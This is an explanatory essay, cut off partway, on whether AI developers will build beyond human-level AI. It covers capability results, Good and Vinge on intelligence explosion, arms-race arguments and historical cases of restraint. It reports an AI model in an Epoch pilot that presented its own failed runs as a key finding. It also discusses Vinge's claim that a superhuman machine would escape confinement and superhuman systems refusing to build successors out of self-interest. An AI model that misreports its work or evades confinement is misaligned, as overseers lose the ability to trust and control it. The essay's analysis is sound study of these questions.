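# Will AI developers push past human-level AI? Their enthusiasm, their incentives and what might restrain them

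## What the question asks and where AI stands

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, would do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Some of the companies that hope to build it say openly that they are aiming higher. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a survey of expert opinion by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, reports a marked rise in the number of efforts explicitly aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Some of these efforts come from companies with no other purpose, and others from established firms such as Meta and Alibaba.

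The question here is whether developers are likely to keep improving their AI systems once those systems match people, or leave them at that level. A company's stated goal doesn't settle this, since the company may later drop it because the work looks too dangerous, customers do not want the product, or a government forbids it. Whether superhuman AI would be good or safe is a separate question, which matters here only where a belief about safety changes what a developer, a customer or a legislature does.

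### What counts as past human level

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reconstructed Good's reasoning using a three-grade scale that is still the clearest available. By "AI" Chalmers means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. For "AI++", which he also calls superintelligence, he suggests a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

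The gap between the first two grades is wide. A system could improve for years, from the level of an average person to that of the most gifted one, and still not be AI+. Speed does not count, so a machine that reasoned like an average person but a thousand times faster would still be only AI on this scale. Chalmers also measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, so a machine's grade does not depend on whether it is conscious.

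The scale assumes that intelligence is a single quantity. Chalmers grants that many people doubt this, and he shows how to restate the argument in terms of particular capacities, such as programming ability, and compare systems on each. He also warns that abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines, and this warning has held up well.

"Past human level" has more than one meaning. A system can be superhuman in a single field, as chess programs have been since the late 1990s, and useless outside it. It can be better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, which is roughly what Chalmers calls AI+. Or it can be a superintelligence, which he calls AI++.

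Writers do not reliably keep these apart. Amadori and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in all domains, or even the combined intelligence of humanity. The lower end of that definition is only AI+, so a company that announces plans for superintelligence may mean either grade. Writers use "AGI" just as loosely. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, uses it to mean an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealings with other people and, as he says, most actual jobs. By that standard, he judged Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, to be "almost" AGI. Two months earlier, the newsletter Latent Space had reported that Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Anthropic's chief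 rival, said at the launch of his company's GPT-6 Astra that AGI was already here.

### What AI could and could not do in December 2026

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. Sixteen years later, AI systems outperform the best people in some kinds of work but still fall short of an ordinary competent employee in others.

The most striking case is in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread, had remained unproven since 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a printed version would be far too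 long for any human to check.

A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven unable to accept a false one.

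"Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote in a note that Mint quoted in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also said that he was publishing the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported in *AI #196*. A professional mathematician took part throughout, and there is more to mathematics than finding proofs. But no person had reached this result before, though the best mathematicians had tried for generations.

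Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also lists two open problems in black hole physics among those the new model solved before its release.

AI's results on paid work are more mixed. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, including graphic design, architecture, audio, video and data analysis. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, explains that human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same job. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When the test appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the record was 15.8%, and on 10 November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, almost twice the score of the next model.

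The test behind these figures consists of 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, worth more than $140,000 in total, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). A person needed an average of 29 hours per project. AI does best at sound, images, written reports and gathering data. It does worst where many files must fit together, as in a 3D model of a house that has to be right from every side, and it also often fails at programming jobs. The test includes no conversations with clients or assignments that run for months, so the 41% result for these projects can't be extended to all remote work.

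The score has doubled about four times in thirteen months, which is very fast, but a percentage cannot keep doubling for long. The standard of comparison matters more for this question, because evaluators compare the AI with a freelancer whom a client hired, not with the best designer or architect alive. A score of 100% would therefore show human-level ability at this kind of work, but not whether the AI was superhuman at it.

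Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on work closer to an ordinary office job. It gave them tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. In the first round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. But a model would need to score 100% on a task before Epoch could hand it over, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it.

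A careful junior colleague would probably have caught some of the errors. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of answers so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under study. Claude Fable 5.1 drew a graph too crowded to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch's house style. The models generally did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones.

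Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capability, met the employee standard on any task. However, Epoch had already removed one task, drawing a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually managed it in one try and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails.

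Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2 help explain how one model can look both very strong and very weak. He asked it for an original research paper, and he rated the resulting study of company registration fees above what he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the study was 182 pages long and unpublishable, because the model had responded to every criticism by adding another analysis and never cutting anything. When he asked for a website about a famously hard literature course, the first version was accurate but joyless. The model could fix such faults within minutes once he pointed them out, but it had not detected them on its own.

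OpenAI's newest model draws similar complaints. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes the remark in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He agrees that the model solves extremely hard problems, but adds that it has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

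Developers have therefore already built AI that is superhuman in some individual fields. Whether they will build AI that is superhuman across fields, or superintelligence, remains in dispute. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, it is also hard to say where human level lies.

### The companies, and AI that builds AI

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are San Francisco companies whose main business is AI. Google, which develops the Gemini models, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, pay for their AI work largely out of advertising. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make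 up the model and run it.

The leading AI developers are close together. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's index, and that Google was nearer to the top than at any time since February. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model scored about as well as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier.

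All of them could in time gain from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. When a company's human researchers improve a model, they think of a better training method, write the code, run a trial, read the results and decide what to try next, so their speed limits progress. If AI took over all of these steps, each new model would develop its successor, and a model that is better at research should produce a better successor, or produce it sooner. Shortages of chips and electricity could still slow progress, although Amadori and colleagues note that AI might ease those as well, for instance by speeding up chip design.

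Parts of this are already happening. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called the model the automated AI research intern he had been waiting for, according to Latent Space. The Macedonian news site Denar reported in *Anthropic шокираше* that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the pace of the company's AI progress, though with much uncertainty. A doubling is a large effect, but people could still be directing the work, and it does not show that each generation of models will speed up development of the next by more than the last one did.

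### Three expectations

Chalmers predicts that AI will lead to AI+ (AI above human level) and then to AI++ (AI far above human level), but only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from building the smarter systems they are able to build. People who disagree about what developers will do disagree mainly about how strong these obstacles are.

- Developers will continue past human level, because they want to and because money and rivalry reward each further step.
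- Developers will not go past it, because their own caution, a lack of demand or the law will stop them.
- Developers will continue more slowly, and will at times hold back the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up, without ending that growth.

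## The case that developers will keep going

Long before any company set out to build human-level AI, people predicted that AI would pass straight through that level. I. J. Good worked out the first version of the argument in the early 1960s, when programs could play draughts and prove elementary theorems. Thirty years later, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge added rivalry between firms and between states. The case for continued development needs both Good's argument, which is mainly about what machines could do, and Vinge's, which is mainly about what people would do.

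### Good's machine that designs machines

Good (1962) argued in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby but only about a million of those years passed in human form. He thought a machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but that spending a small percentage on top of that would achieve "the level of the baby Newton and better". The owners could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

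If those proportions are even roughly right, ordinary human ability is an odd place to stop, because the builder already has nearly everything that genius requires. Good made this point in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in reply to B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in a machine that was merely as intelligent as a person. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought that an ultraintelligent one might be built for twice the cost. On this view, a human-level machine is worth building only as a step toward a more intelligent one.

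Each machine would then design a better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines.

Good opened his 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. According to Gizmodo, he believed that the arms race, pollution and war called for better thinking than people were managing on their own. In his earlier paper he had hoped for giant strides every month in medicine and other sciences, and for useful political and economic advice, including advice on problems the machines themselves would cause, such as unemployment, and overpopulation once disease was gone. He ultimately wanted a single machine under United Nations control, and he imagined that an American and a Russian machine might make contact by satellite and decide to join together. His guess for the date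 was 1978.

Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him often leave out this condition. His enthusiasm for building the machine early therefore rested on an assumption about control that many who now share his forecast reject.

No such machine had been built by 1978, or by the end of the twentieth century, though Good had judged in the 1965 paper that one more likely than not would be by then. We can infer little about restraint from these misses, because the engineering was harder than Good supposed and nobody had the chance to turn the machine down. He had allowed for such difficulty in 1962, when he wrote that machines might turn out to have a ceiling and be useful only for looking things up, translating, and composing uninspired music and poetry, though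 he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

### Vinge on why a ban would fail

Good gave his readers reasons to want the machine, while Vinge (1993) argued in *Technological Singularity* that it would arrive whether or not people wanted it. The paper, first given at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, used the word "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and old ways of predicting the future stop working. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

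Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would never happen, and he described how it might fail. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose could be right that machine minds are impractical. Or a single brain cell could do far more computing than most experts believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware would then stop improving in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. These are all technical failures, and Vinge did not include a decision by people not to go ahead.

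Vinge left it out because he thought such a decision could not hold. He wrote that work towards the goal would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic edge, so a country that forbids the advance only ensures that someone else gets it first. Every country can follow this reasoning and can see that the others are following it too.

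Vinge's argument also challenges the hope that developers will keep going, but carefully. He argued that if they built rules into a superhuman machine to keep it safe, rules strict enough to work would also make it less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous model. He also didn't expect isolating the machine to help. A person locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly, he argued, would surely find a way out after some years of the prisoner's own time.

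Vinge reached this conclusion despite his unease. He wrote that he would feel more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. He attributed them to "humans' natural competitiveness" and what technology makes possible, and thought people could choose only the starting conditions.

Chalmers heard the same reasoning at West Point, the United States military academy. In a footnote to his 2010 paper, he recalls asking cadets and staff whether the military or another branch of government might try to stop the creation of human-level or superhuman AI. The consensus was that it would not, because this would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. They thought the government would see superhuman AI as risky in American hands but far riskier in Chinese hands. A seminar discussion is weak evidence of what a government would do in a crisis, but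 it does show that military people readily make this argument, including some who thought the technology dangerous.

The historian Michael Bess reached a similar view with more regret. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) says he would welcome it if humankind kept postponing such machines until someone could guarantee their safety, but he thinks the historical record gives little reason to expect this. The machines would give their creators immense power. Without effective regulation, he expects a gradual and messy series of improvements that blur the line between narrow and general AI. This differs from Good's explosion and is in one way harder to interrupt, because no single step stands out as the one to refuse.

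### Chalmers's version, and what could defeat it

Good and Vinge both move quickly from machines as clever as people to machines far cleverer. Chalmers goes step by step and asks what each step needs, with separate premises for human-level AI, AI above human level and superintelligence. He has each of the last two follow "soon after" the one before, which he defines generously as within decades.

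The middle step matters most for whether developers will stop at human level. Chalmers bases it on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent ones. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent people. Copying a brain in software might hit the same limit, since beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities from data and practice, does look extendible to him, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading models come from machine learning, so developers are already using one of the methods that Chalmers expected to lead past human level.

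The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended for ever. In his reply to critics, Chalmers answered that this step of his argument requires only a small, finite improvement to a human-level system, since that would put it above the human level.

The last step does need improvement to continue, and Chalmers restates Good's chain mathematically. Suppose each system can build a successor that is more intelligent by at least a fixed ratio, say 1.1. By the forty-ninth generation, intelligence will have grown more than a hundredfold. This result depends on the ratio holding up. If a gain of 10% leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, and there is no explosion. Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious technical obstacle. He doubts that they would set in early,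 because small differences in ability between human designers seem to produce enormous differences in what they design. He compares Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance.

None of this yet shows what anyone will do. All three premises include the words "absent defeaters", and Chalmers uses the term only for obstacles that leave an existing ability unused. If it covered anything that might prevent superintelligence, the argument would show only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

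He sorts defeaters into two groups. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are a lack of will or a contrary will. People may not care to build the next system, or they may use legal, financial or military means to stop others from building it. Either kind can arise before AI reaches human level, just after it does, or much later, when the systems able to build successors are themselves machines.

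In a commentary on Chalmers's paper, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) wrote that superintelligence may be likely, but how likely depends on how likely the defeaters are. Those defeaters are also the source of most of the uncertainty in forecasting what developers will do. Chalmers's argument still narrows the question, because someone who accepts his technical steps but expects AI to stay at human level has to name the war, shortage, change of heart or law that will keep it there.

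### Developers who know the danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, updated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect companies to continue unless somebody makes them stop. They want governments to stop the work because they believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

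Unlike Good and Vinge, who had to imagine the machine's builders, Yudkowsky and Soares can point to actual firms. They hold that OpenAI and other major companies are already trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything, according to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of their book. *The Problem*, their institute's summary of its position, adds that the pace of AI has caught governments and voters unprepared.

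If the danger is as great as Yudkowsky and Soares think, self-interest alone ought to stop the people in charge. They offer two explanations for why it hasn't in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the book's online supplement. One is self-deception, which they find to be common among inventors. Thomas Midgley, the engineer behind leaded petrol, got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. The other is acceptance, since many heads of AI companies acknowledge that AI smarter than people is a threat and talk about having reconciled themselves to it.

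They also speak from experience. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, another page of the supplement, they recount telling Sam Altman and Elon Musk, before the pair helped found OpenAI, that the plan was foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, against his push to make AI systems ever larger before he joined OpenAI. All three went ahead. This is one side's account of private conversations, but the outcome is public, and it suggests that warnings may not be enough. Commercial pressure doesn't explain Altman and Musk's decision, because OpenAI had no customers or investors to satisfy when they were warned.

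A cynic may suspect that executives talk about danger to make their products sound powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, correctly, that an executive's motives cannot settle whether the danger is real. Motives do matter for predicting what the executive will do, but here the cynical and charitable readings support much the same prediction. An executive who talks about danger for effect has given no reason to expect restraint, and one who means it has so far kept building. Professed worry is therefore weak evidence that a company will stop. In the supplement, *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* makes the related complaint that even the more careful firms are reckless.

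### The argument in five premises

These writers differ over whether the result would be welcome and how fast it would come. Their reasons for expecting it fit together into one argument:

1. People can build AI with abilities above the human level.
2. Developers want to build it.
3. Buyers and investors reward them for building it.
4. Rivals gain on any developer that stops.
5. No authority stops all of the developers.

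The conclusion is that developers will continue past human level.

The argument depends on the first premise, that AI beyond human level is possible. It also requires a motive, but either desire or reward is enough. A company whose founders dream of superintelligence would continue without customers as long as somebody covered its bills, and a company without that dream would continue if each improvement sold well. Reward also matters because the work is expensive, and a developer that wants to continue may be unable to pay for it. Google and Meta, with their advertising income, could continue without earning money from AI for longer than a company that depends on investors.

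Rivalry matters only if some developers are reluctant to go past human level. Suppose one of two developers would rather stop there and the other would not. Without rivalry, the first stops and the second continues, so superhuman AI still arrives, but from one company instead of two. With rivalry, the first continues too, because it fears losing its customers or its influence over how the technology turns out. Now suppose each would gladly stop if the other did, but neither trusts the other to stop. Both may then continue, to an outcome neither wanted. Vinge had this situation in mind when he wrote that even universal fear would not halt progress.

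*What if we just didn't build AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists money and competition as separate forces behind the AI race. The distinction, which writers often blur, is useful because a company with no competitors could still earn more from a better product, and armed forces that earn nothing from AI could still fear a rival's. The post describes competition as a process of selection in which one company finds a way to do valuable work better and more cheaply, and those that fail to adapt go under. Such selection would work even if developers had no enthusiasm for AI, because it removes the companies that hold back. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* applies the idea to governments as well as corporations and predicts that competition among them will lead engineers to build ever smarter machines.

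The argument always needs its last premise, because even a developer with ambition, paying customers and a rival close behind will stop if a government closes its data centres. The word "all" matters because an authority that can reach only some developers leaves the rest free to continue. Rivalry also makes that authority slower to act against the developers it can reach, as the cadets at West Point understood. Rivalry between states is therefore both a premise itself and a reason to believe the last one. It would be a much weaker reason if the main rivals agreed to stop together and could check that each was keeping its word.

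Each of Chalmers's defeaters except disaster would break a premise on this list. A lack of will would break the premises about desire and reward, and active prevention would break the one about authority. He classes prevention as motivational because he treats humanity as a single agent that might decide against superintelligence, but for a developer, a law is a circumstance that others impose. To account for disaster, a complete version of the argument would need to add the premise that no war or other catastrophe destroys the industry first.

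Developers will keep going only if several conditions all hold, so that outcome is less certain than any one of the conditions. If the technical possibility, the motive and the absence of an effective ban each had a 90% chance and were independent, the chance of all three would be about 73%. In practice they affect one another. Strong demand, for example, gives legislators a reason not to ban the product.

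### Whether the conclusion follows

Chalmers himself gives the first reason for doubt. He writes that someone who can do a thing will do it if sufficiently motivated and in reasonably favourable circumstances. Without either condition, they may not. He thinks the most likely obstacles are motivational, and that most people may not want human-level AI built as it draws near. The enthusiasm that developers and customers have today may therefore fade as it gets closer.

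Defenders of the argument can answer that developers would have to lose their motive nearly everywhere and for a long time. If one company stops, little changes while others continue, and Chalmers doubts that even active prevention could succeed indefinitely. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, but also says it is far from obvious that there will be any. This is a good answer to someone who expects temporary caution to stop development for good, but a weaker one to someone who expects a delay. The argument allows decades for each step, so it is compatible with a pause of ten or twenty years, which would matter a great deal to the people living through it.

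Another doubt is that if AI systems come to do most of the design work, they may decline to build their successors. Good noticed in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for instance by growing larger. Chalmers adds that superhuman systems might be intelligent enough to see that successors were against their interests, or that people might design them to be unwilling. He thinks a single system that greatly valued building better ones could overcome this if it came first, but if it came later, the others might hold it in check. This problem affects the step just past human level less than later steps, because people still direct the research for that first step, and a developer whose model refused to help could train another.

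Vinge's position also contains a tension. He says that rivals will race for the advantage and that nobody will be able to confine the resulting machine, but a machine its owner cannot control is a doubtful advantage. A government that believed both claims would have no more reason to build the machine first than second. The same problem applies to the prize Good described, which is worth having only if the machine is docile.

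The best answer is that each improvement short of the uncontrollable one brings its owner sales or military strength, and nobody knows in advance which improvement will be uncontrollable. Developers also disagree about where the danger starts, so the least worried of them can set the pace for the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares's two kinds of executive, the self-deceived and the reconciled, would both carry on in this situation. But this answer makes the forecast depend on ignorance. If developers and governments agreed on where control would fail, and could see that point coming, they would largely lose the motive to take that step.

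The most damaging objection to Vinge's argument is that countries have held back from some technologies that promised a competitive advantage. If such an advantage always defeated a ban, those technologies would have been built. Because his principle has exceptions, it can't show that AI won't be another.

Vinge's defenders could make a narrower claim, which his wording partly supports, that the advantage of automation in particular is too compelling to forgo. Unlike most weapons or drugs, automation helps with nearly everything, including the development of more automation, so a country that gave it up would fall behind in all fields at once, perhaps by a growing margin. It also advances in small steps of the sort Bess describes, each useful and none obviously forbidden, whereas a ban works best on something inspectors can recognise. The narrower claim is much more plausible than the sweeping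 one, but logic alone can't establish it, because it depends on how large the advantage is compared with the fear and on how hard a ban would be to enforce.

Vinge's argument also depends on who the "someone else" is. He imagined progress continuing even if every government was afraid of it, but then the work would have to go on in secret or under a government that was cheating. That is easier to believe of a technology that many people can develop cheaply than of one that needs enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. Only a handful of companies now train the most capable models, so a determined group of governments would have fewer developers to watch than Vinge's argument suggests. But those companies are close behind one another and work in more than one country. If a single company or country stopped today, someone else would very probably get there first, as Vinge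 predicted.

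## The case that developers will stop or be stopped

Vinge's claim that a ban only hands a technology to somebody else has historical exceptions, some of which have lasted for decades. In these cases, governments, companies or scientists left alone a technology that they could have built and would have gained from. People who expect similar restraint with AI add that it might kill its makers, which is a stronger reason to hold back than any that applied to cloning or nuclear power.

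### Joy, Kurzweil and how much to give up

The best-known early call to hold back came from Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker he had co-founded. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building with single atoms and molecules) share a danger that older weapons lacked, because their products could copy themselves. He expected machines by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day, which he thought enough for intelligent robots.

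Joy considered building defences against each technology, but expected the defences to be about as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He saw one remaining option, which he called relinquishment. People would limit the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy knew how hard this would be. Physicists had started work on the atomic bomb for fear that Hitler would get one, yet they carried on after Germany surrendered. Joy attributed this mainly to momentum, since the first test was close. His hopeful example was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally and without preconditions. He described the motive as self-interest. Such weapons take enormous effort to invent but are easy to copy, so American research would eventually have armed terrorists and hostile states. The same reasoning would apply to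 AI wherever rivals can easily copy or steal a leading model.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied within months. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) called giving up technological progress "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He thought that abandoning a broad field would drive it underground, leaving it to the least responsible people. He also argued that nanotechnology couldn't be cancelled like a single project, because it grew out of a trend towards smaller parts in every industry.

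But Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He endorsed a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything that can copy itself in the natural environment. He and Joy therefore agreed that people should relinquish some technology, but disagreed about how much.

Kurzweil's objections are strongest against giving up AI altogether, which few people propose. A developer that refused only to go past human level could still sell everything below it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, proposes a plan of this kind in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants governments to block systems that combine great autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Developers could still build "Tool AI", which can be very capable but does not combine all three to that degree. Governments would enforce this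 mainly through a legal cap on the computing power used to train or run a system.

Aguirre's proposed ban is narrower than a ban on all AI, but much broader than the nanotechnology guideline, which would have required its signatories to give up almost nothing. Aguirre writes that companies hope to capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human labour. His proposal would forbid the systems best suited to doing that.

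### Why someone who fears the technology would not race

The most influential modern case that slowing AI is possible is *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts. Grace starts from the ordinary arms race, where each side does better by building weapons whatever the other side does. She then changes one assumption, so that whoever builds the weapon destroys everyone, themselves included. A side that builds it when its rival would have held back brings about its own death, and a side whose rival builds it dies anyway and gains nothing by building its own, so having a rival is no reason to race.

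Under that assumption no treaty is necessary, because accurate information would be enough to stop most people from building the machine. Grace compares building it to eating sand, which almost everyone avoids without any agreement because they know it would do them no good.

Few people are that sure of disaster, so Grace also considers a builder who has a fair chance of surviving and, if it survives, of taking everything. In her example, each side should then do what the other does, building if the rival builds and holding back if the rival holds back. To hold back, the rivals need to trust each other, but neither has to act against its own interests. If disaster is very unlikely, the situation is an ordinary arms race again. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out a formal version for states, in which racing is still the better choice when the two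 are nearly level and fear each other more than they fear losing control.

The argument is sound, but the danger will restrain only developers who believe in it. Grace reported that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%. That is alarming but far below the near-certainty that would make racing pointless, and the field kept growing. The people who think the work is suicidal are also the most likely to leave, so the decisions fall to colleagues who worry less.

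Self-interest can also give people a reason to press ahead. Grace notes that some people hope advanced AI will greatly lengthen human life. A twenty-year delay would hardly matter to future generations, but someone now aged seventy might die just before the life-extending treatments arrive. A person with that hope could accept a substantial risk of disaster out of self-interest.

Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant heads of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, but said she had little evidence for this. Later events count against her guess. In May 2023, as Roussel and colleagues recall, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their companies went on building more capable models.

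### How common restraint is

Grace also argues that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody seriously tried to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939. If an invention that valuable could go undeveloped for a decade when nobody opposed it, deliberate opposition should be able to hold a technology back for longer. Her list of valuable technologies that people slowed out of caution or ethical concern includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators barred human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

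Matthijs Maas compiled a longer list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Between 31 and 38 states seriously considered building nuclear weapons, and most ended up without a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. Some of the cases were accidental. English investors, for example, ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

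AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It collects cases in which someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms to others. AI should be easier to resist than these technologies, since its developers would also suffer the worst outcome.

Long lists prove little, however, because their entries differ so much in what people gave up and why. Five cases with well-known histories are more informative.

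### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1976

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have combined from different organisms. By the summer of 1973 they could insert genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut, and some of them feared creating a new disease. The biochemist Paul Berg, whose own experiments had prompted some of the alarm, met with seven colleagues in April 1974 and drafted an open letter calling for a pause. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, *Science* published it on 26 July 1974. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied.

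The pause was narrower than its reputation suggests. Time's *Doomsday* reports that the group asked for a temporary ban only on the experiments it thought most dangerous, which involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and decided, despite some loud objections, that the research should resume under strict rules.

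The National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the work in the United States, issued those rules in July 1976. The rules assigned a level of containment to each type of experiment. The strictest laboratories had airlocks and showers, and some experiments required bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed laws but passed none. The agency could enforce its rules by withholding money.

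*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may agree to prohibitions on their own research. The rules agreed there did forbid some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. But the participants wanted the science to go ahead, and they preferred to write the rules before somebody else did. Within a few years, experience had convinced them that the dangers were minimal. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counted hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health.

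Berg doubted that the same method would settle later disputes, partly because so many of them involved economic self-interest. Even during the pause, in November 1974, Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique, and one of the inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Still, the scientists paused before the industry existed, whereas AI researchers would have to stop while investors and customers were waiting for the next model.

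### Cloned and gene-edited children

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many people expected human clones to follow. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that between 1997 and 2002 the magazine Wired routinely argued that human cloning was the future and that everyone should get used to it. Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote there that fear of clones was a form of racism.

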